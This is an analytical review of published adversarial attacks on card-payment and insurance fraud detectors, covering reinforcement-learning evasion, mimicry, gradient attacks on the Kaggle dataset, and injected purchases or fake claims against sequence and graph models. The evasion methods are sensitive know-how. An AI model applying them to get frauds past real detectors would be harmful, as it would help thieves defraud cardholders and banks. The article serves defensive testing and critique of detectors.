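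The reward is the same for an approved payment of €5 as for one of €500, so the program may learn to make purchases too small to interest a thief, and FRAUD-RLA's success rates can't be converted into losses. The Milan studies measured euros stolen, and their results show that the safest attack is not always the most profitable.

### Copying genuine payments

Lunghi and colleagues compared FRAUD-RLA with a simple mimicry attack, in which the attacker collects some genuine payments, fits a statistical model to their controllable features, and draws each fraud at random from that model. Unlike FRAUD-RLA, mimicry requires genuine payments, but a sample of 1,000 worked about as well as the bank's entire training set. The researchers tried four statistical models and compared FRAUD-RLA with whichever did best in each setting, which favours mimicry.

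Mimicry works well if the attacker can set every feature. On simulated payments, 86% of such frauds evaded a random forest. The rate fell to 57% when the attacker could not control the merchant's aggregated features, and to 26% when it could not control the customer's either. The features it cannot control can still reveal the fraud. For example, an ordinary daytime purchase of €45 remains suspicious at a shop where a third of last month's payments were fraudulent. The mimicry attacker also does not learn from the bank's decisions, so it keeps submitting the same mix of payments however many the bank declines.

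### Results on simulated payments

The simulated payments come from the generator described in the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Transaction data simulator*. It gives each customer a typical payment amount and shopping frequency, places the customers on a map, and has them buy from nearby merchants. The bank in the experiment approves a payment only if a machine-learning model and a handwritten rule both accept it. The rule declines any payment with a feature in the most extreme tenth of the training values, which stops the program from getting payments approved by using absurd amounts.

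The table gives average success rates. "Out of reach" means that the attacker can neither see nor change those features.

| Aggregated features out of reach | Detector | Best mimicry | FRAUD-RLA, 300 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random forest | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| None | Neural network | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Merchant's | Random forest | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
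| Merchant's | Neural network | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Customer's | Random forest | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Customer's | Neural network | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Both | Random forest | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Both | Neural network | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The last two rows show the situation closest to that of a thief with a stolen card. On ordinary frauds the two detectors were almost equal, with recall of 0.82 for the forest and 0.81 for the network, so a bank that compared them only on ordinary test data would see no reason to prefer either. Against FRAUD-RLA, the network let through more than three times as many frauds as the forest. FRAUD-RLA also learned quickly. Judging by the averages, the network stopped about 60 of the first 300 attempts, about 10 of the next 700, and about 50 of the last 3,000.

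The program learned almost nothing against the forest. Its success rate over the last 3,000 attempts was about 29%, barely above the rate for mimicry. The forest also misses 18% of ordinary frauds, which means many of the frauds that passed might have passed without any disguise.

How the generator creates fraud probably explains much of this resistance. *The dataset we'll use (primarily)* lists its three rules. Every payment above 220 is fraudulent. Two merchants chosen at random each day have only fraudulent payments for the next 28 days. Three customers chosen each day have a third of their payments multiplied by five and marked as fraud for 14 days. With the handbook's default numbers of customers and merchants, the compromised merchants should account for about six in ten frauds. Those payments have normal amounts and times, and only the merchant's recent fraud rate distinguishes them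 from legitimate ones. If the attacker can't change that rate, changing the amount won't keep a model that relies on the rate from detecting the fraud.

The network learned from the same data, so it is less clear why it failed. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier findings that forests are more robust than neural networks, but those findings don't explain why. The program may have succeeded by finding values that no real payment can have. It picks a value for every controllable feature from a continuous range, and the researchers leave categorical features to future work. In the handbook's standard feature list, two of the three features that describe the current payment are yes-or-no flags, for night and weekend. If the experiment didn't round them, the program could have submitted a payment with a weekend flag of 0.4. Such values could help the attacker against a neural network, whose score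 can change with any change in the flag, but not against a tree, which only tests whether the flag is above or below a cut-off.

A different problem may make the forest look harder to fool than it is. In the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline feature transformation*, a customer's average spending includes the current payment. FRAUD-RLA's procedure keeps the unknown features fixed, lets the program choose an amount, and scores the combination without recomputing the averages. Suppose a thief spends €300 on a card with no other payments that day, so the one-day average is €300. If the program lowers the amount to €60, the average should also fall to €60, but the procedure leaves it at €300, which still suggests fraud. If the experiment used the handbook's features unchanged, some of its altered payments were impossible, and a real attacker might get more than 28% of payments past this forest.

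### The same attack on real card data

Lunghi and colleagues also ran the attack on the Kaggle card dataset, a public set of real European payments from September 2013. Most of its columns are anonymous combinations of the original features, so it is unclear which columns a thief could change. The researchers therefore assigned them at random to the controllable, known and unknown groups. The next table gives the results after 4,000 attempts.

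| Columns the attacker can't change | Forest, mimicry | Forest, FRAUD-RLA | Network, mimicry | Network, FRAUD-RLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 25%, all unknown | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| 50%, all unknown | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| 75%, a third of them known | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.96 |

The forest caught 91% of ordinary frauds in this dataset, a higher share than on the simulated payments, but it did far worse under attack. Even when the attacker controlled only a quarter of the columns, 64% of frauds passed, compared with 28% in the hardest simulated setting. It is therefore too strong to conclude that random forests resist this attack. Here, the attacker's success rate rose slightly, from 64% to 69%, when it knew two-thirds of the columns it could not change instead of a third.

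The Kaggle attacker controlled seven or eight features (a quarter of 30 columns), against three in the handbook's list, which may explain part of the difference in results. But the number of controllable features can't be the whole explanation. In another of the paper's experiments, Lunghi and colleagues generated artificial points with 64 features and let the attacker set 16 of them. Only 6% to 7% of attempts passed the forest when the two classes were well separated, compared with 61% when they overlapped heavily. The forest's resistance seems to depend on how well the features outside the attacker's control separate the two classes.

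The Kaggle result is more likely due to the random assignment of columns than to heavy overlap, which is unlikely given how well the forest separated ordinary frauds from genuine payments. In the simulated setting where only 28% of frauds passed, the attacker could neither see nor change the merchant's fraud rate, which is probably the most revealing feature. In the Kaggle test, a random draw will often give the attacker some of the most revealing columns. Each column is also a blend of original features, so changing one may amount to changing several features together, which a thief at a checkout can't do. The paper reports results by the share of columns the attacker controlled, not by which ones, so its results can't confirm this explanation.

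Detectors trained on real payments with readable features appear closer to the simulation in this respect. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Real-world data* trained a small decision tree on real card payments, and the main fraud pattern it found was a recently compromised merchant terminal combined with many payments by the customer in the past day. A thief can't lower the terminal's fraud rate, and repeated attempts on one card raise the payment count. Lunghi and colleagues are now studying whether a bank can make a model robust by training it to rely mainly on features the attacker can't control or see. As a simpler first check, an auditor can measure how well a fraud model performs when it has only those features.

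### How realistic the experiment is

The researchers balanced all their datasets, so half of the payments were fraudulent. They argue that this doesn't directly affect FRAUD-RLA. That is true of how the program learns, but the balancing does change the detector. The forest's recall of 0.82 and precision of 0.95 on balanced simulated data imply that it flags about 4.3% of genuine payments. At the European rate of one fraud in about 7,000 card payments, it would raise several hundred false alarms for every fraud it caught. A bank would have to raise the threshold, and more frauds would then pass with or without an attack. The extreme-value rule is also probably stricter than any rule a bank could use. Both the balanced data and this rule make the attacker's task harder in the experiment than it would be in practice.

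Most of the other simplifications help the attacker. The detector never changes, while a bank would retrain its model as cardholders reported the frauds it had accepted. Lunghi and colleagues suggest that such updates may come too late to stop a fast attack. But speed is also risky for the attacker, because thousands of similar payments in a short time change the aggregated features of the merchants involved. In the experiment, an attempt doesn't affect the features of the next one. The program also learns the true decision immediately, while a real thief faces delayed blocks. At a real checkout, a decline may also just mean that the card has expired or reached its limit.

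Whether 4,000 attempts is too many depends on the target. Against the neural network, the program averaged 80% success over its first 300 attempts, so it didn't need thousands. Against the forest with all aggregated features out of reach, thousands of attempts made little difference. They matter mainly in cases between these two, for example when only the customer's history was out of reach and the program took more than 1,000 attempts to overtake mimicry. If the attacker loses a card with every decline, 4,000 attempts would use up about 120 cards against the network and about 2,900 against the forest.

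Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report* found more than 142 million stolen card records for sale on criminal marketplaces in 2025. But many banks issued those cards, and each bank has its own fraud-detection model. An attacker who wants to learn how one bank's model decides needs hundreds or thousands of cards from that bank. An attacker with cards from many banks could instead target a payment company whose model scores all of them.

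Lunghi and colleagues intend FRAUD-RLA for testing detectors. They say that categorical features, limits on payment frequency and other obstacles would prevent criminals from using it directly against a real system. For testing, comparing the attack's success rates against two detectors on the same data is more informative than either rate alone.

### How real fraudsters probe payment systems

Criminals already learn from approvals and declines on a very large scale. In card testing, they make payments with stolen cards, often for small amounts, to find out which cards still work. Recorded Future identified more than 1,350 merchant accounts that criminals used for testing in 2025. It also found 27 million card records exposed in Telegram channels that offer card generation and testing. Some testing services abused the payment pages of legitimate organisations, including a US state court system.

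A related practice, enumeration, is the automated guessing of card numbers, security codes and expiry dates, according to American Banker's *Visa threat report highlights NFC relay attack*. VentureBeat's *How Visa is using generative AI to battle account fraud attacks* puts losses from enumeration at $1.1 billion in one year and names scripts and networks of hijacked computers as the usual tools. Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) says the company blocked 13% more enumeration attacks over six months, and that losses from enumeration in the second half of 2025 were 16% lower than a year earlier. Visa credits its own defences for the decline and gives no absolute figures.

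Criminals use card testing and enumeration to find out whether a card is valid, whereas FRAUD-RLA is designed to learn which payments the fraud model accepts. But testers do adapt to detection. Recorded Future had not seen 94% of the 2025 testing merchants before, which it attributes to criminals avoiding merchants that banks have already flagged. A new merchant has no record of fraud, so a criminal can switch merchants to change an aggregated feature that FRAUD-RLA treats as fixed. The random forest might therefore be easier to beat in an experiment that let the attacker choose among merchants.

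*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that fraudsters change their payments after a decline. The researchers studied 26 million payment events from about 1.3 million users of a platform run by the payment company Ant International, with target payments from March 2025 to January 2026. In one fraudulent sequence, someone rapidly retried the same amount on several cards after rejections, then continued with a lower amount. The researchers turned this pattern into a rule, which matched 3.95% of the validation sequences that ended in fraud and 0.25% of those that ended in a genuine payment.

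The pattern is about sixteen times as common before fraud, but it is absent from 96% of fraudulent sequences. Fraud is also so rare on most platforms that a rule based on it would mainly catch genuine customers whose cards were failing. A person or a short script could lower the amount after several rejections without any machine learning. The sequences show that real fraudsters respond to feedback, as FRAUD-RLA assumes, but they give no evidence of a program that learns a model's decision boundary.

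He and colleagues used reinforcement learning for defence. Their program, PaySeqGen, infers from real fraud sequences what fraudsters seem to prefer in each situation, then generates new sequences for training detectors. FRAUD-RLA's designers, by contrast, fixed the reward in advance. In a 30-day test on live traffic, the share of all frauds that fell within the 2% of payments ranked riskiest rose from 40.66% to 43.85% for one detector and from 41.79% to 44.63% for another. The retrained system caught 393 additional fraudulent payments and prevented US$9,738 in losses, a small sum. He and colleagues did not test the retrained detectors against FRAUD-RLA or any other adaptive attacker.

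There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of criminals training a machine-learning model to get payments past a fraud detector. Visa states that attackers use AI to "rapidly iterate and adapt tactics", and a Visa executive told American Banker, in *Visa sounds the alarm on AI fraud* (2026), that fraudsters can refine their methods in near real time. Neither statement describes an attack that learned from a fraud model's decisions. Most of the AI use that Recorded Future documents is in scams, such as writing phishing messages and choosing victims. Its closest example to such an attack is a proof of concept from April 2025, in which a criminal forum user described how AI shopping agents could automate fraud and imitate human behaviour to avoid device checks.

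The situation is similar in network intrusion detection, where researchers have studied adversarial attacks for longer. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of a real attacker using a model's gradients to evade detection. Simple changes that require no knowledge of the model are more practical for attackers there.

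The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. A bank that missed several hundred frauds would see approved payments and later complaints, but its records wouldn't show whether a person or a learning program had chosen the amounts. Banks also rarely publish their losses in enough detail for outsiders to check. Cartella and colleagues showed that a deployed system can be vulnerable. They achieved a 13.6% success rate against a fraud detector in production, using adversarial examples they had first built against their own model.

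## A gradient attack on anonymised card data

Lunghi and colleagues limited FRAUD-RLA to some of the columns in the Kaggle card dataset. *Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same dataset but gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and control of every column. The attack cut a logistic regression's recall from 0.92 to 0.56, and 94% of the altered frauds that the regression missed also got past a random forest. The attack moved 28 of the 30 columns by more than one standard deviation each, in a way that no one making a payment could reproduce, although the paper calls the alterations subtle.

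### The Kaggle card dataset

The dataset contains 284,807 payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013, according to Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015). Of these, 492 (0.172%) are fraudulent. That is about twelve times the European fraud rate for card payments in 2024.

Each record gives the time and amount of the payment and 28 anonymous columns, V1 to V28. The publishers supplied these columns, which are principal components, in place of the original features for confidentiality. Principal component analysis replaces a set of features with new columns, each a weighted sum of all the old ones. It chooses the weights so that the new columns are uncorrelated and ordered from most variable (V1) to least (V28). Without those weights, an outsider can't convert a component back into facts about a payment.

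The dataset is popular because it is real and free, but it contains few frauds. A test on a fifth of the payments includes only about 100, so each fraud missed lowers recall by about one percentage point.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the attack for images. It changes a record x in a single step:

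x* = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the model's loss, which measures how wrong its output is for a record x with the correct label y, and θ is the model's learned parameters. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives the direction in which changing each feature increases the loss. The attack keeps only the sign of each entry, so every feature moves up or down by the same amount, ε.

Logistic regression makes the effect easy to calculate. The model computes the log-odds of fraud, which are the logarithm of the probability of fraud divided by the probability of no fraud, as a weighted sum of the features:

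z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A payment with log-odds above 0 has a fraud score above 0.5. If the payment is fraudulent, the attack lowers every feature with a positive weight and raises every feature with a negative one. The log-odds after the attack are

z* = z − ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Suppose a model has two features with weights of 0.8 and −0.4, and gives a fraudulent payment log-odds of 3, a score of 0.95. The absolute weights add up to 1.2. A step of 2.2 lowers the log-odds by 2.64 to 0.36, a score of 0.59, so the model still flags the payment. A step of 3 lowers them by 3.6 to −0.6, a score of 0.35, and the payment passes. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that, for logistic regression, no other change of at most ε per feature lowers the score further.

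### The fall in recall

Fok and colleagues trained the logistic regression on 80% of the payments. Because frauds were scarce, they used SMOTE, which creates artificial frauds by interpolating between real ones. They then attacked the frauds that the model had flagged in the remaining 20%.

| | Before the attack | After a step of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Precision | 0.17 | 0.11 |
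| Recall | 0.92 | 0.56 |

The paper reports that 36 altered frauds passed undetected. The figures are consistent with a test set of 101 frauds, of which the model flagged 93 before the attack and 57 after it. The attack therefore succeeded on 39% of the frauds it altered. Accuracy stays at 0.99 because fraud is rare.

The model was a weak detector even before the attack. Its precision was 0.17, so it raised about five false alarms for every fraud it caught.

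### How large a step of 2.2 is

One value of ε means the same thing for every pixel in an image because all pixels use the same scale, but the columns of the card dataset have very different scales. The table below shows the one altered fraud that Fok and colleagues print in full, alongside the standard deviations from *Advanced Logistic Regression in TensorFlow 2.0*, a training notebook on notebook.community.

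| Column | Original value | Altered value | Standard deviation in the dataset | Step in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | −2.14 | −4.34 | 1.96 | 1.1 |
| V2 | 1.39 | −0.81 | 1.65 | 1.3 |
| V5 | −1.16 | −3.36 | 1.38 | 1.6 |
| V26 | −0.47 | 1.73 | 0.48 | 4.6 |
| V27 | −0.41 | −2.61 | 0.40 | 5.5 |
| V28 | −0.15 | −2.35 | 0.33 | 6.7 |
| Amount | 19.73 | 17.53 | 250.12 | 0.009 |

The step is at least 1.1 standard deviations for all 28 components, and is smallest by this measure for V1, which varies the most. Half of all payments have a V28 between −0.053 and 0.078, and the step is about 17 times as wide as that range. A V28 of −2.35 is possible, since the column runs from about −15 to 34, but the attack shifts every component in this way at once.

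The amount, by contrast, hardly changes, and the time moves by 2.2 seconds. Fok and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack targets the abstract components rather than the details of the transaction. A simpler explanation is that they didn't rescale the columns. The method adds 2.2 to or subtracts it from every column, which is a lot for a component and almost nothing for an amount. The notebook, like much work on this dataset, puts all columns on a common scale before training.

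*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, rescales numerical features to a standard deviation of 1 and uses a step of 0.1. On that scale, the step in *Foe for Fraud* is 11 to 67 times as large as the one in *FraudBench* for the components in the table.

The attack probably needs large steps here because the dataset has few columns. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute image models' vulnerability to their many inputs. With n features and an average absolute weight of m, the log-odds move by ε × m × n, so many tiny changes add up to a large one. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 inputs, while a record in the card dataset has 30.

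### Why a fraudster can't set principal components

Even a much smaller step would be hard to reproduce in a real payment, because the attack treats each component as if it could be changed independently. A fraudster chooses things like the amount and the shop, and each choice can affect many components at once, in proportions that the analysis has fixed.

Take a toy dataset with two original features, the amount of the payment and the cardholder's average past spending, both on a common scale. Let the components be

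V1 = 0.7 × amount + 0.7 × average
V2 = 0.7 × amount − 0.7 × average

Suppose the attack lowers V1 by 2.2 and raises V2 by 2.2. Solving the two equations shows that the amount would have to stay the same while the cardholder's average past spending fell by about 3.1 standard deviations. The thief can't change past spending. Lowering the amount, which the thief can do, lowers V1 and V2 together, so it never produces the combination the attack requires.

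In the real dataset the problem is worse. A thief who controls three original features can reach only a three-dimensional slice of the 28-dimensional space of components, and we have no reason to expect the attack's altered record to lie in that slice. The record may also be infeasible. Researchers who don't have the original features can't check for either problem, which is why Zeng and colleagues use this dataset only as a control when studying the effect of feasibility rules.

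A bank that uses principal components in its own model is better placed to test changes a thief could make, because it has the component weights. Its testers can change the original features, recompute the aggregated ones and convert the result into components.

### Why recall stops falling at 0.56

Fok and colleagues found that recall fell steadily as they increased the step to 2.2, then stayed at 0.56 for larger steps. They conclude that the attack has a maximum effectiveness.

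That can't be true of logistic regression. By the formula above, a fraud passes as soon as ε exceeds its log-odds divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Log-odds are finite, so every fraud should pass once ε is large enough, and recall should reach zero. In an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, the same method raised a logistic regression's error rate from 1.6% to 99% when the task was to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives the general rule that an attack with no limit on the size of its changes needs improving if it doesn't succeed every time.

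The paper offers two explanations for the plateau. The first is that large changes make the frauds unrealistic and easier for anomaly detection to spot, but the experiment had no anomaly detector, and a linear model's score keeps falling as a record moves further in the same direction. The second is that some records move so far past the decision boundary that further changes make no difference. This explains why the 36 frauds that passed continue to pass, but not why the other 57 never cross the boundary.

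A more likely cause is that the computed gradient is zero for those 57 frauds. This is an inference, since the paper doesn't report the gradients. For a fraud with score p, the gradient of the usual loss is −(1 − p) × w, which shrinks as p approaches 1 while keeping its sign. But computers store a limited number of digits, so a score rounds to exactly 1 when the log-odds exceed about 17 with 32-bit numbers, or about 37 with 64-bit numbers. The computed gradient and its sign are then both zero. The attack multiplies that sign by ε, so even a larger ε leaves the fraud unaltered, and the model still flags it.

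Some details of the study fit this explanation. The changes in the printed fraud differ from 2.2 by about one part in ten million, which is typical of 32-bit numbers, although the software may have computed the gradient more precisely. The model was also probably very confident. If SMOTE made the two classes equal in size, it would have raised every payment's log-odds of fraud by roughly 6.4, the logarithm of the ratio of genuine payments to frauds.

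A well-known precedent in image recognition comes from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which examined defensive distillation, a training method that seemed to make networks resistant to attack. Distillation made the inputs to the network's final step about a hundred times larger, so the outputs were extremely confident and most gradients rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. These zero gradients initially caused the fast gradient sign method to fail, but it still failed after Carlini and Wagner rescaled those inputs, and they couldn't explain why. Their own attacks, designed to avoid zero gradients, succeeded every time.

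Two other causes are possible but seem less likely. If the largest step was only a little above 2.2, a gap in the log-odds between the 36 frauds and the other 57 could produce a short flat stretch. The software could also have limited how far each column could move. Fok and colleagues used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which accepts optional minimum and maximum values for features, according to its documentation (*art.estimators.classification.scikitlearn*). If those limits were the extremes of the data, however, different columns would reach them at different steps, many of them far above 2.2, so recall would level off gradually.

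Comparing the 57 frauds that the model still flags with their originals would show whether rounding is the cause. If it is, they will be identical. The researchers could then repeat the test, taking the direction of the step from the signs of the model's weights, which never round to zero in this way. Recall should fall below 0.56 and continue to zero.

If the gradient did vanish, an auditor reading such a curve cannot treat 0.56 as a lower bound on the model's recall, and the frauds that seem most resistant are those the attack never altered.

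### Transfer to a random forest

Fok and colleagues next gave the 36 successful frauds to a random forest trained on the same data, and 34 of them passed. The forest had been the better detector, with a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 1.00. (The paper's table of its decisions matches those figures only if the rows and columns are swapped, which gives 96 of 101 frauds caught. A split that preserved the fraud rate, as the paper describes, would have put 98 frauds in the test set.)

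The 94% transfer rate therefore covers only the 36 frauds that had already fooled the first model. The 34 that also passed the forest are 37% of the 93 frauds the attack targeted. The small sample makes the 94% rate quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 82% to 98%. The forest missed only five frauds before the attack, so the alterations caused at least 29 of the 34 misses.

In the Milan experiments, by contrast, only 16.1% of the frauds altered to fool a neural network also fooled a random forest. The data, models and attacks differ, but the step size may explain much of the gap, because a shift of several standard deviations will cross many of the forest's cut-offs. The paper doesn't compare its attack with moving the same frauds by 2.2 in random directions, which would show how much of the effect comes from the logistic regression's weights and how much from the distance.

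The transfer test is a grey-box attack by the definitions used for the other experiments. It gives the attacker a lot of information, because the attacker's model learned from the same payments as the forest, with the same 30 columns. The researchers call it a black-box attack because it uses nothing from inside the forest.

### What follows for live payments

The study shows that someone who could set the inputs of these two models to any values could get many frauds past both. At a bank, an insider with access to the scoring system or a tester could do this, but a thief with a card number could not. The experiment gives no estimate of how many real payments such a thief could get approved. Fok and colleagues conclude that adversarial attacks are a systemic risk to fraud detection, but 36 altered records from 2013 are far too little evidence for that.

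For logistic regression, a bank can get a more relevant figure without running an attack. It can take the raw features a thief controls, work out how far each could realistically move, and calculate the largest total drop in the log-odds, including the effect on any aggregated features that depend on the current payment. The model would still flag any fraud whose log-odds exceed the threshold by more than that drop. The same calculation over all 30 anonymous columns doesn't show which frauds would still be caught, because nobody outside the dataset's publishers knows which changes a payment could produce.

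## Attacks on models that read payment sequences and account networks

The models in *Foe for Fraud* read one row of numbers for each payment. Some newer fraud models also read a customer's earlier payments in order, or the links between accounts, cards and devices. An attacker facing such a model can leave the fraudulent payment unchanged and add other payments or accounts around it. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021) added two to six purchases to each customer's history, which changed between 27% and 88% of predictions in their main black-box test. However, their models predicted age, departure and loan default, not fraud. In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2024) simulated gangs that hide fraudulent insurance claims among fake ones. Their attack on the insurance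 data had little effect on two of the three specialised fraud detectors.

### Reading payments in order

Aggregated features, such as the count and average of payments, lose the order of events. They are the same for payments of €1, €2 and €400 within ten minutes as for payments of €400, €2 and €1, but only the first series looks like someone testing a stolen card before using it. A sequence model can distinguish the two because it processes payments in order.

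In *TREASURE*, Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025) describe such a model at Visa. They group payments by card, sort them by time and turn each one into a list of numbers. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, then learns how much weight to give each earlier payment. It trains by predicting the card's next payment, including the merchant and amount, and whether the network approved or declined the current one. Learning what usually comes next also lets the model pick out payments that don't fit. Yeh and colleagues report that it detected abnormal behaviour 111% better than Visa's production systems. According to *CADENCE* (2026), Nubank and Featurespace have trained similar models, and PRAGMA, another such model, was trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users.

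### Passing information along links

A graph neural network treats accounts, cards or payments as points in a network and links those that share something, such as a device. It combines each point's features with a summary of its neighbours' features, often an average. Repeating this step carries information across two or more links.

Suppose the features are a single suspicion value between 0 and 1. If an account has d neighbours with an average value of μ, and an attacker adds b neighbours with a value of z, the new average is

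(dμ + bz) / (d + b)

If an account has four neighbours averaging 0.8, adding one neighbour with a value of 0 lowers the average to 0.64. If it has only one neighbour, with a value of 0.8, the same addition lowers the average to 0.4. Accounts with few links are therefore easier to disguise. Real models pass many learned numbers between accounts instead of one, but adding harmless-looking neighbours can dilute those too.

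Ant International uses both kinds of model in live card payments. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines the histories of the user, card and device with a network of users and an ordinary table of features. From June to October 2026, the researchers compared it with two older models on 30% of the platform's transactions. In the first eight weeks, when the models only scored payments, the 0.5% of transactions that the new system ranked highest contained 29.79% of the risky ones, compared with 7.39% for boosted trees. The histories contributed most. In an offline test, removing them cut average precision from 3.89% to 1.06%, while removing the network cut it to 2.94%.

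### Adding purchases to a customer's history

Fursov and colleagues used payment histories from three financial institutions, which recorded the merchant category, amount and time of each payment. They trained the target models on 65% of the data and the attacker's substitute model on the other 35%, so the attacker knew a lot about how the institution's customers spend. Most of the results come from recurrent networks, which read one payment at a time and update a running summary of the history.

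Some of their attacks replace past payments, which a customer can't do. The more realistic attacks add purchases to the end of the history, chosen in one of two ways. In the first, a model trained to fill gaps in payment histories proposes plausible purchases, and the attacker keeps the set that most misleads the substitute model. In the second, the attacker starts with random purchases and uses the substitute's gradient to find merchant categories that mislead it more. The table shows the share of predictions that changed when the target and substitute were the same type of recurrent network.

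| What the model predicts | Average history | Accuracy before attack | Changed by plausible purchases | Changed by gradient-chosen purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group, first dataset | 86 payments | 56% | 51% (2 added) | 53% (4 added) |
| Age group, second dataset | 42.5 payments | 66% | 75% (2 added) | 81% (4 added) |
| Whether the client will leave | 48.4 payments | 67% | 38% (2 added) | 54% (4 added) |
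| Loan default | 268 payments | 86% | 27% (6 added) | 56% (6 added) |

The paper describes its main measure as the share of cases the model still classifies correctly, but the formula counts predictions that stay the same. The paper's other figures agree with the formula, so the table follows it. A changed prediction can correct a mistake as well as introduce one. On the first age dataset, the model was wrong 44% of the time before the attack, so some changes may have been corrections.

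In their summary, Fursov and colleagues say they can fool the model with a probability of at least 0.8 by changing two payments or fewer on average. Only one attack in this comparison achieved that. It chose two purchases one after the other and changed 88% of predictions on the second age dataset.

The results also varied when the attacker's substitute was a different type of network from the target. With a convolutional network as the substitute and another kind of recurrent network as the target, the purchases chosen using gradients changed 20% of predictions on the second age dataset and 70% on the first. An attacker who couldn't test the real model would have trouble predicting how well the attack would work.

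Fursov and colleagues give no success rate for adding random purchases, so it is also unclear how much choosing them carefully matters. *Looking around you* (2025) used the gradient attack to test models that also take in other customers' behaviour. With small steps, the attack didn't change the merchant category of the added purchases, so it was equivalent to adding random ones.

### Detecting the added purchases

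Fursov and colleagues tried two defences. The first, adversarial training on about 15,000 adversarial histories, made the model resistant to most of the attacks on the second age dataset, but not to one that replaced past payments with plausible ones.

The second defence was a separate model for telling altered histories from real ones, tested on data where guessing would be 50% accurate. It recognised added purchases with 97% to 100% accuracy. The plausible replacements, which would require rewriting the bank's records, were the hardest to detect, with an accuracy of only 42% to 66%.

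The detector's high accuracy on added purchases is less impressive than it looks, partly because the gradient attack kept choosing from a small set of merchant categories (about 8% of those available), an easy pattern to learn. The detector also trained on the attacks it later faced. Half of its test cases were attacks, so its accuracy doesn't show how many false alarms it would raise if attacks were as rare as real fraud. The researchers didn't test an adaptive attacker, who would choose purchases that also evade the detector.

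These experiments match the situation of a loan applicant better than that of a card thief. An applicant can make a few purchases before applying, and the bank then judges the whole history. A fraud model usually scores the latest payment, so a thief would have to make the purchases that disguise the fraud before the fraudulent one, and the model would score each of those too.

### Hiding fraudulent claims behind fake ones

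Choi and colleagues studied multi-target graph injection, an attack in which a gang tries to make a graph neural network classify several of its fraudulent records as genuine at once. The gang can't alter existing records, but it can add a limited number of new ones, choose their features, and link them to each other, to the fraudulent records and to nearby genuine ones.

Earlier attacks mostly added records one at a time, with a fixed number of links for each. Choi and colleagues' program, MonTi, first selects up to 128 existing records near the gang's. A transformer then processes those records, the gang's records and the planned fake records together, and produces all the fake records' features and links in one step. MonTi can give some fake records more links than others.

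The researchers used three datasets: news articles, Yelp reviews and medical insurance claims. Only the insurance data is financial, and none of the three contains payments. The insurance dataset has 122,792 claims from an unnamed insurer, of which 1,264 are fraudulent. A fake record in this dataset is a false claim, which the gang might file with help from a doctor or an insurance agent.

The next table shows the share of the gangs' fraudulent records that each detector missed. CARE-GNN, PC-GNN and GAGA are graph neural networks designed to detect fraud, and the attacker's substitute was a simpler, general-purpose network. "Best earlier attack" is the most successful of the older methods in each row.

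| Data | Detector | No attack | Best earlier attack | MonTi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | CARE-GNN | 16.4% | 18.3% | 18.6% |
| Insurance claims | PC-GNN | 16.2% | 20.1% | 19.8% |
| Insurance claims | GAGA | 15.7% | 23.4% | 27.3% |
| Yelp reviews | CARE-GNN | 29.8% | 34.8% | 55.6% |
| Yelp reviews | PC-GNN | 59.1% | 63.6% | 94.2% |
| Yelp reviews | GAGA | 28.0% | 28.8% | 29.6% |
| News articles | CARE-GNN | 48.0% | 60.7% | 88.4% |
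| News articles | PC-GNN | 55.6% | 66.3% | 89.4% |
| News articles | GAGA | 21.7% | 25.8% | 41.3% |

MonTi outperformed earlier attacks by a wide margin only on news and reviews. On insurance claims, it raised the share of missed frauds by about 2 to 12 percentage points, and an older method did slightly better against PC-GNN. The results depended heavily on the detector. When the target was a general-purpose network of the same type as the substitute, MonTi raised the share of missed insurance frauds from 28% to 99% for one design and from 17% to 100% for another.

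Choi and colleagues suggest several reasons why the results differ between datasets. The insurance features are yes-or-no values, which leave an attacker fewer options than continuous ones. The news data has denser links and larger gangs, and gang size had a strong effect in that dataset. Against CARE-GNN, the attack raised the share of missed records from 48% to 59% for the gangs with the smallest neighbourhoods and from 55% to 99% for those with the largest.

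When MonTi's links were replaced with random ones in the test on news articles, the attack kept roughly three-quarters or more of its effect against each of the three detectors. A bank that runs this kind of test should therefore include random additions, to see how much a gang could achieve without machine learning.

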